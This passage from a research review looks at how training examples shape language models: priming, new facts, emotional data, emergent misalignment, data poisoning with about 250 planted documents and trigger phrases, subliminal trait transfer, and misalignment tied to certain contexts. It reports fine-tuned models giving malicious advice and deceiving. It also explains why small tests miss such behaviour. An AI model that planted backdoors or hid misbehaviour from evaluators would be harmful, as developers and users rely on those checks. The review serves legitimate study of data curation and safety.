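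The researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had caused some of the strongest priming, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Ordinary paraphrases reduced priming less, as did adding sentences that spelled out the claim's logical consequences. This supports the idea that the keyword's low probability helps to cause priming.

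The second remedy is to discard the largest 8% of parameter updates during training and apply the rest. This reduced median priming in PaLM 2 by 96%, while memorisation of the text and performance on Wikipedia text stayed about the same. Discarding only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Sun and colleagues had expected the largest updates to matter most for learning the text, and they do not know why discarding them works. This method does not require anyone to identify the texts in advance, though rewriting is easier to apply to a few important texts.

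### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Training on new facts can also worsen a model's answers about facts it had already learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a PaLM 2 model each question many times, using ten different sets of example questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

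The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A linear formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × share of data known and learned − 8.3 × share of data unknown and learned

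For a dataset in which half the facts are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.1% when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. The harm is therefore proportional to the number of unknown facts the model has learned, which can be much smaller than the number in the data.

A model fine-tuned on facts that the original model answered correctly only some of the time scored 43.6%, while one fine-tuned only on facts that it already answered reliably scored 40.5% at its best. A filter that removes every fact the model answers inconsistently would discard these useful examples.

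Later experiments showed that the kind of new fact matters as well as the number. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts with realistic names, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop never exceeded 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects similarly.

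The choice between their two remedies depends on whether the model needs to learn the new facts. If it does, developers can use self-distillation, which adds a training penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. In their main experiment with real facts, this cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. If the model doesn't need the new facts, developers can update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. With this method, the model learned the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of its accuracy.

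Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that new facts did more harm when the training data had no familiar facts of the same type. Each type was one attribute of a person, such as their university. Replacing a small share of the university facts with unknown ones did limited damage if the other known facts stayed in the data, but accuracy fell much faster when the researchers removed those too. Filtering out familiar examples as redundant can therefore make the unfamiliar ones more harmful. Adding a small amount of known material late in training repaired much of the damage.

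### Flagging texts before training

Sun and colleagues' result suggests a check that a curator can run before fine-tuning, because measuring a keyword's probability does not require any training:

1. Use the exact model that is about to be fine-tuned, since a fact that surprises one model may be familiar to another.
2. In each text, mark the word that carries the new claim, such as "vermilion" in the sentence about joy.
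3. Calculate the model's probability for that word, given everything before it in the text.
4. Flag the text if the probability is below about 0.001, and find out whether the claim is an error, a fiction or a true but unfamiliar fact.
5. Correct or remove errors. If a true fact is worth teaching, rewrite the text with stepping stones and keep familiar examples of the same type in the data.

The average loss on the text is a poor substitute for the third step. A keyword with a probability of 0.0002 has a loss of 8.5 nats, but in a passage of 200 tokens it adds only about 0.04 nats to the average. Names of several tokens need a separate threshold, because multiplying the token probabilities can give a very low probability even for an ordinary name.

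The threshold of 0.001 comes from only 12 keywords, so it is worth testing on the model in question. A curator can fine-tune copies of the model on a few flagged and unflagged texts, then compare the keyword's probability on other prompts about the same theme before and after fine-tuning. The check is less useful for pretraining from scratch, because an untrained model assigns a low probability to almost every word.

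Some harmful facts will also pass the check. A model may give the right country for an invented town a probability well above 0.001, because there are only about 200 countries to choose from, yet Kaplan and colleagues found that training on large numbers of such facts made its answers about real places worse. For question-and-answer data, it is therefore safer to also sample several answers to each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and count how many facts of each type the model never gets right.

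## What emotionally charged and harmful examples teach beyond their content

Emotional intensity, harmfulness and surprise are easy to confuse. A furious complaint about a late bus is intense but harmless, and its wording may be predictable. A calm sentence recommending a dangerous dose of a drug is harmful without being intense, while the claim that joy is vermilion is surprising but neither intense nor harmful. Only surprise enters the training loss directly. If intense or harmful examples have a disproportionate effect for their number, this is probably because of what the model already associates with such text.

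### Training on beliefs about the self

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on short emotional replies teaches it more than how to write them. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, attention, explanations for events and willingness to try.

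The study used six beliefs about oneself: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday situations, as someone who held that belief. All six sets used the same situations and questions, and at most 1.2% of the replies in any set contained a word that named a belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each set.

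The test was a questionnaire of 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. Five parts of the questionnaire covered things that the training questions had not, such as how to cope with a problem or why an event happened. In these parts, training raised the rate at which the models chose the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%.

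Several controls make simpler explanations less likely:

- **Fine-tuning itself.** Models trained on neutral replies to the same situations did not show the shift.
- **Valence, or a general turn towards positive or negative replies.** This would have raised all three negative beliefs equally, or all three positive ones. Among choices with the same valence as the training data, the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52%, compared with 33% by chance. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" even more.
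- **Textual overlap.** None of the 576 questionnaire replies appeared in the training data. Removing the questions most similar to it changed the results by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked.

The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. The researchers added an "I don't know" option to 817 factual multiple-choice questions, then looked at those that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model had answered correctly without it. The "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" a probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the "capable" versions. The ratio ranged from 2.7 to 5.6. The phrase itself can't explain this, because it occurred in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, which had a smaller effect.

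How the sentences appeared in the training data also mattered. The table shows the average shift, in percentage points, for each of four ways of presenting the same sentences.

| Presentation in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
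| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned the sentences about equally well in each format, so the formats differed in how far the learning spread. Labelling a distressing passage as an example can reduce its side effects, but in this experiment about half the shift remained.

Every example in the main training sets was emotional, so the study does not show that a few emotional examples can dominate a mixed dataset. Even when the researchers diluted the data, at least a fifth of the replies came from the target belief. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of intensity, because the researchers tried to keep it similar across beliefs of the same valence.

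Part of the shift may also be a general preference for one kind of reply. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply got after the prompt "Say something", only 6.1 points of Llama-3.1-8B's shift remained, and it no longer clearly favoured the trained belief over others of the same valence. Some side effects were unrelated to emotion. After training on the neutral replies, two models were 23 and 33 points less likely to suggest seeking help when a user was in distress, apparently because they had learned to talk like an ordinary person.

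### Distress-like outputs in Gemma

Some models write distressed replies even though no one deliberately trained them to. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly rejected their answers. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs with Google's Gemma-3-27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's highest-scoring replies broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

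To find out where in training this arises, the researchers compared three pretrained models with versions further trained as assistants, scoring how each continued the beginning of a reply. The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly. Starting from a neutral opening, the pretrained Gemma expressed high frustration in 2% of continuations and the assistant version in 6%, while the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Later training therefore seems to have amplified the behaviour in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's later training data, so they could not tell whether emotional examples were responsible.

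Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Training once with DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles reduced the average share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to other kinds of question, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall. Most of the rejected replies were only moderately frustrated. Two-thirds scored 3 for frustration and only 33 of the 280 scored 5 or more, so training did not require many extreme examples to stop the model from producing extreme outputs.

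Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary ones, did not reduce frustration. One variant slightly increased it, possibly because it made the model's replies wordier. Trying to correct such a model by fine-tuning it on data with the emotional replies filtered out may also fail, since that is closer to supervised fine-tuning on calm replies than to DPO. Even after DPO, when the researchers started the model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

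Extreme examples seem to matter more when a model is meant to express strong emotion. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO to write at a requested emotional intensity consistently fell short of it. Including extreme targets and a larger, more varied pool of candidate replies made the models' positive and negative tone about 54% more responsive to the request. A developer who removes all intense text may therefore get a model that cannot write a convincing angry character.

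### Emergent misalignment and the persona account

Harmful examples can have broad effects without any emotional content. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which made the flawed code an appropriate response.

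*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

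Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it give malicious answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. One explanation is that the model learns to write as many personas during pretraining, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona because that makes the bad replies more probable and so lowers the loss. The persona's other behaviour is strengthened with it, including malicious answers on other subjects.

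Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One feature, which responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

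Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor. The comparison is not entirely fair, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave absurd answers more often, and the scoring excluded these as incoherent, but it gives no reason to think that the most outrageous examples do the most damage.

The models could instead have learned to give bad advice on one subject only. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn this narrower solution, but the general one is more stable and more efficient. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict the broad effect.

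In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model switches wholesale to an evil persona. They used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to the more similar prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and the malice of the answers. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such pattern. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and used the best-performing layer, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker.

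Format also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The advice format generally had the stronger effect.

These results do not rule out personas, because a persona could be more active the more closely a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. The distance measure predicts which prompts will get malicious answers, but it does not explain why bad car advice leads to suggestions of bank robbery. Wang and colleagues changed that behaviour by changing one feature, which is stronger evidence about its cause.

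A model trained on negative emotion can learn to express worthlessness without becoming malicious. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B models on beliefs about the self, then asked them the questions used to detect emergent misalignment. At most 0.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for versions of the same model trained on harmful advice.

Profanity is a less clear case, because it is intense in tone but need not be harmful. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that fine-tuning on profanity changed a model's behaviour broadly, but produced a different persona from the one that insecure code produces. In the same study, language models gave lower scores to profane answers even when told to judge only their content, so some of the measured misalignment may be a reaction to tone.

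### Which bad advice matters most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and used approximate influence functions to estimate how much each piece contributed to misaligned answers. They then tried various ways of choosing a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

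| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful | No significant change |
| Rated least harmful | About 47% |

The harmfulness ratings came from WildGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text. How extreme an example looks is different from how much it influences the model, so deleting the worst-looking fifth of a harmful dataset may achieve very little. On a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, however, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence.

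The most influential examples look mundane. One gave a digital strategist clearly bad advice, telling them to avoid courses and post randomly on social media. One of the least influential was merely unhelpful, recommending a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence score. Removing the least influential examples may have raised the rate of misalignment because many of them were close to ordinary advice and diluted the effect of the rest.

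Training loss, one measure of surprise, also predicted the differences poorly or not at all. This does not contradict Sun and colleagues' finding about surprising keywords, because average loss can be low even when one word is very improbable.

The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Some of this gap may reflect differences in how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Training on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad answers about careers, from about 95% to just under 80%.

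A list of dangerous examples made for one model may not suit another. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career advice. Scores from other models still helped with filtering, but usually less than the model's own scores did.

### Can harmless data do the same?

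One objection is that any unusual training data can erode a model's safety training, even if the data is harmless. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* raised this possibility based on results from a model fine-tuned on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. An earlier experiment found a similar effect with unpopular tastes in art and music.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%). After training on 200 harmless examples about excrement, 47 of 1,039 were misaligned (4.52%). An earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code, so a rate of about 5% is not good evidence that harmful content was responsible.

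The rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, the same answers gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judging model and on how the scores and cut-offs were handled. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

One reply to the objection is that Wang and colleagues found no comparable misalignment after training on correct advice. But correct advice is also more familiar to a model than bad advice, so this does not fully test the effect of unusual data. Wu and colleagues provide a better test. They trained models on data that was unusual for an assistant, yet almost none of the models' answers were misaligned. They used the same model and eight basic questions as Gupta and colleagues, but a different judge, and their models' short answers may have left less room for harmful suggestions.

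Paulo and colleagues also removed a phrase from their judge's instructions that Gupta and colleagues had criticised as leading, and the scores barely changed. Their rate of 45% is far above the harmless baselines, though it comes from a different model, judge and set of questions. More importantly, they mainly compare models trained on different parts of the same dataset and scored by the same judge. Removing one fifth of the data lowers misalignment and removing another fifth raises it, which an effect common to all unusual data would not explain.

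### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of emotional intensity. To do that, a study would have to compare equal numbers of examples with the same content, written with different degrees of emotion.

The closest study is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025). They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users said they were sad, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11.9 points. Two models trained on cold, emotionally neutral versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better.

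Tone alone can therefore change accuracy on unrelated questions. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one degree of warmth and rewrote every reply. The warm replies may also have been more agreeable, which would help explain why the warm models more often endorsed users' false beliefs. Emotional text does not always reduce accuracy. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on emotional versions of reading passages improved question answering by about 10%.

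*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) did vary intensity, but in prompts rather than training data. Slight, moderate and extreme emotional wording changed accuracy on medical questions only modestly, with no consistent trend. A similar design for training data could work as follows:

1. Write several hundred replies in neutral, mildly emotional and extremely emotional versions, with the same claims, length and format.
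2. Ask people to rate intensity and harmfulness separately, and calculate how surprising each version is to the model before training.
3. Add an unemotional version that is as surprising as the extreme one, for example by using unusual but neutral wording.
4. Mix equal numbers of each version into ordinary data, at shares from well below 1% up to 100%, and train several models on each mixture.
5. Test factual accuracy, willingness to answer and misalignment on unrelated prompts, with a judge that does not penalise strong language.

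The third step matters most because extreme wording is often both more emotional and less predictable. If the extreme version changed unrelated behaviour more than the equally surprising neutral one, intensity would have an effect separate from that of surprise. The mixtures with small shares of extreme examples would then show whether a few are enough to produce that effect.

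## How the effect depends on the number and share of examples

A dose-response curve shows how a model's behaviour changes as its training data contains more of some kind of example. Few measured curves are straight lines from zero, as they would be if the effect were proportional. In some experiments, the number of examples matters much more than their share. In others, the examples seem to have no effect below a threshold, or adding harmless data makes an unwanted behaviour more common.

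### A near-constant number of documents

The clearest evidence that the effect is not always proportional to the share of examples comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants documents in the training data. These documents often teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour triggered by something such as a particular phrase in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

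In the main runs, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect were proportional to that share, it would have been about 22 times weaker in the largest models. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the smaller share. But the result held when the team kept the model size fixed and trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

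Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued pretraining an existing model and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In 161 fine-tuning runs for *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) independently found that whether a model learned a planted behaviour depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share.

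A likely reason is that ordinary text does not contradict the planted documents. Training fits a model's probabilities to each context separately. If a trigger phrase occurs only in the planted documents, the text after it always shows the planted behaviour, however large the rest of the dataset is. The number of planted documents still matters because the model needs enough training steps to learn the link. A single rule also takes up little of the model's capacity. Thousands of separate biographies take up more, and Gu and colleagues found that these had to reach a minimum share of the data before the model learned them.

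Anthropic, which took part in the study, claims the finding only for simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Gradual curves

The share matters more when bad examples compete with good ones over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

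relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

If the exponent a is 1, the damage is proportional to the corrupted share. The exponent would be 2 if the clean model were at the minimum of a smooth loss curve and a little corrupted data moved the parameters by a distance proportional to its share. Because the curve is flat at the minimum, the loss would rise with the square of that distance. A tenth of the corruption would then do a hundredth of the damage, which would be a good reason to ignore small amounts.

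The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so this argument is incomplete. Halder and colleagues suggest that it omits a heavy tail in the data. They worked out the consequences in a simplified linear model with an adjustable tail. For one moderately heavy tail, the exponent is 1.5 when data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and 0.67 when the two grow together. Reducing the corrupted share to a tenth would leave 3% of the damage in the first case and 22% in the second. It is still a hypothesis that large language models work the same way.

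Exceptions to a grammatical rule also seem to weaken learning gradually. The Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn language, predicts that a learner stops adopting a rule once the exceptions pass a certain number. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested this on small language models and found that accuracy declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no sudden drop at the predicted point.

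A small share of misaligned examples in fine-tuning data can have a large effect, which then levels off as the share grows. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a deception rate of 18.9% for a control version of Qwen2.5-7B, 22.8% when 2% of the data was misaligned, and 26.3% when 20% was. The first 2% raised the rate by 3.9 percentage points, and the next 18% raised it by only 3.5. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly reports that 1% to 5% of misaligned examples caused substantial dishonesty, with milder effects at lower shares.

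How the effect changes with the share of misaligned examples can also depend on the model. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear increase in deception until about 30% of the training data was misaligned.

### Thresholds and what the tests can detect

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad answers to find where emergent misalignment begins. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data to cause even mild misalignment.

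The internal feature that the researchers associate with a malicious persona became more active at a much lower share of bad examples than was needed to raise the misalignment score. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score was still zero. The bad examples were therefore changing the model even when the test of its answers did not detect it.

An invented example shows how gradual change can look like a threshold. Suppose that a malicious answer starts with a probability of 0.001%, and that every additional 10% of bad data multiplies its odds by ten. A tester then reads 300 answers:

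| Bad share of the data | Probability of a malicious answer | Chance that all 300 answers look fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% |
| 40% | 9% | Practically zero |

The odds grow by the same factor at each step, but the tester will probably report a threshold between 20% and 30%. With a larger test, the reported threshold would be lower. In *CANARY* (2026), harmful outputs became detectable only when harmful medical advice reached 7.5% of the data, even with a method that amplifies the effect of fine-tuning. The test had only 30 prompts, so if the true rate of harmful outputs were 2%, it would have produced none more than half the time.

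Thresholds for emergent misalignment also depend on training details. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early could therefore make a dataset look harmless at a share that would cause misalignment in a longer run. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor properties of the data, such as the length of the replies, can explain much of the effect. The 25% and 75% figures therefore apply to particular datasets and settings, and developers cannot use them as safe limits.

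### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean examples strengthens the effect of bad ones. The expected result is a weaker effect, or an unchanged one if only the number of bad examples matters. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned small language models on two kinds of example. In trait examples, the prompts all contain the same trigger and the replies come from a source with an unusual trait. In clean examples, the prompts are similar but lack the trigger, and the replies come from a source without the trait.

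The main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that does not show the trait. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls can write lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists may start to prefer owls too, even though nobody could find the preference by reading them. Cloud and colleagues (2026) found that this requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. The lists apparently contain slight statistical traces of the teacher's state, and a student with the same starting point moves towards that state as it learns to imitate the lists.

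Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. After training on 5,000 of these lists, a second copy of Qwen3-8B never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the first copy had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

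The extra training that comes with more data does not explain the result. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on 100,000 trait examples without clean data produced at most 4%.

When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate rose and then fell as the share of trait examples increased. It was 0% with no trait examples, 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% when they made up all of it. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at 46% with a share of 35%, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain.

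Two other experiments produced the same effect without subliminal learning. In one, the trait examples used bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use, again for a user called Michael. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. When trained on 600 trait examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael this way in 8.1% of replies. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received names from the same book that are still in use, the rate was 71.9%. The language model that judged the replies was lenient. A person checked 220 replies from the other model in the experiment that the judge had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent 19th-century character in only 55.5% of them. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but leniency alone would not explain such a large increase.

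In the other experiment, a small network classified images of handwritten digits. The trait examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, mislabelled as 7. The data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network classified 9.8% of new patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. All runs had the same number of training steps, so the type of clean data caused the difference.

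Without clean images of 0 to 4, the network can fit the wrong labels by learning to classify those digits as 7, largely ignoring the patch. If the training set includes clean images of these digits, only the patch can explain the wrong labels.

### A regression model of dilution

Clarke and colleagues formalise this explanation with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. A trait example has two features, the task (such as continuing a number sequence) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let T be the amount of the trait that the model attributes to the task, G the amount it attributes to the trigger, and 1 the full trait. With n trait examples and m closely matching clean examples, the model minimises:

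n(1 − T − G)² + mT² + aT² + cG²

The first term is the error on the trait examples, which contain both features. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The last two are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. At the minimum, (a + m)T = cG, so each clean example makes it more costly to attribute the trait to the task. The trigger's share of the trait is:

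G = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m))

With 100 trait examples and both penalties set to 10, the results are:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (T) | Attributed to the trigger (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Without clean data, the two features always occur together, so the model associates the trait equally with both. With 1,000 clean examples, it associates the trait almost entirely with the trigger.

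In the German experiment, the split without clean data was probably far less even. The task format is much more prominent than a single name, so relying on the task lets the model fit the examples with a smaller change. If we represent this by setting a to 50 and c to 1,500, then with 5,000 trait examples G is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only G affects the answer. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the close match with the measured 0% and 72% is not independent evidence.

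The formula also implies that the effect requires clean data that resembles the trait examples. Unrelated data is not evidence that the task occurs without the trait, so it leaves G unchanged. In line with this, the German and bird-name effects disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean examples. The effect also requires a minimum number of trait examples, because G cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n) however many clean examples there are. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B answered in German 0% of the time after training on 400 trait examples, 18% after 500 and 72% after 5,000.

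Measurements inside the models support the explanation. A student trained on 100,000 trait examples alone shifted slightly towards the internal state associated with answering in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. A student trained on the mixture shifted six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael and hardly at all when it mentioned other names.

The regression model does not explain some of the results. It predicts that trait examples alone never have much effect, but 50,000 or more of them were enough to produce the effect in Gemma-3-4b, the other language model in the study. The regression model also has no training batches, so it cannot explain why, with 500 trait examples, the effect weakened again once there was so much clean data that an average batch contained fewer than one trait example. The language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small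 models, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Mixing in clean data can also confine a harmful effect to certain prompts, so that standard tests miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, as were 8.7% of its replies to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

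The team also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the data, and 25.0% with 90%. Some answers in this format were still misaligned when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The high threshold for code that Wang and colleagues found may therefore apply only to prompts that do not resemble code.

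Individual questions can also follow different curves from the average. Under the Python format, the overall rate rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at several of the shares to check that this was not noise.

A model can learn to misbehave only in a particular context even when its training set contains no benign data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the harmful examples contained a trigger. A Qwen model trained on them without any benign data gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it. With the largest proportion of benign data, the rates were 18.5% with the trigger and 0.5% without it.

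Adding ordinary examples can weaken the effect of bad ones when no feature distinguishes the two. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 pieces of risky financial advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to various questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

### Is less than 0.1% negligible?

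The same percentage limit can be strict for a small dataset and very lax for a large one. If a developer ignores any kind of example that makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples could contain up to six bad ones. A pretraining set of 260 billion tokens could contain 260 million bad tokens, which is over 600 times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

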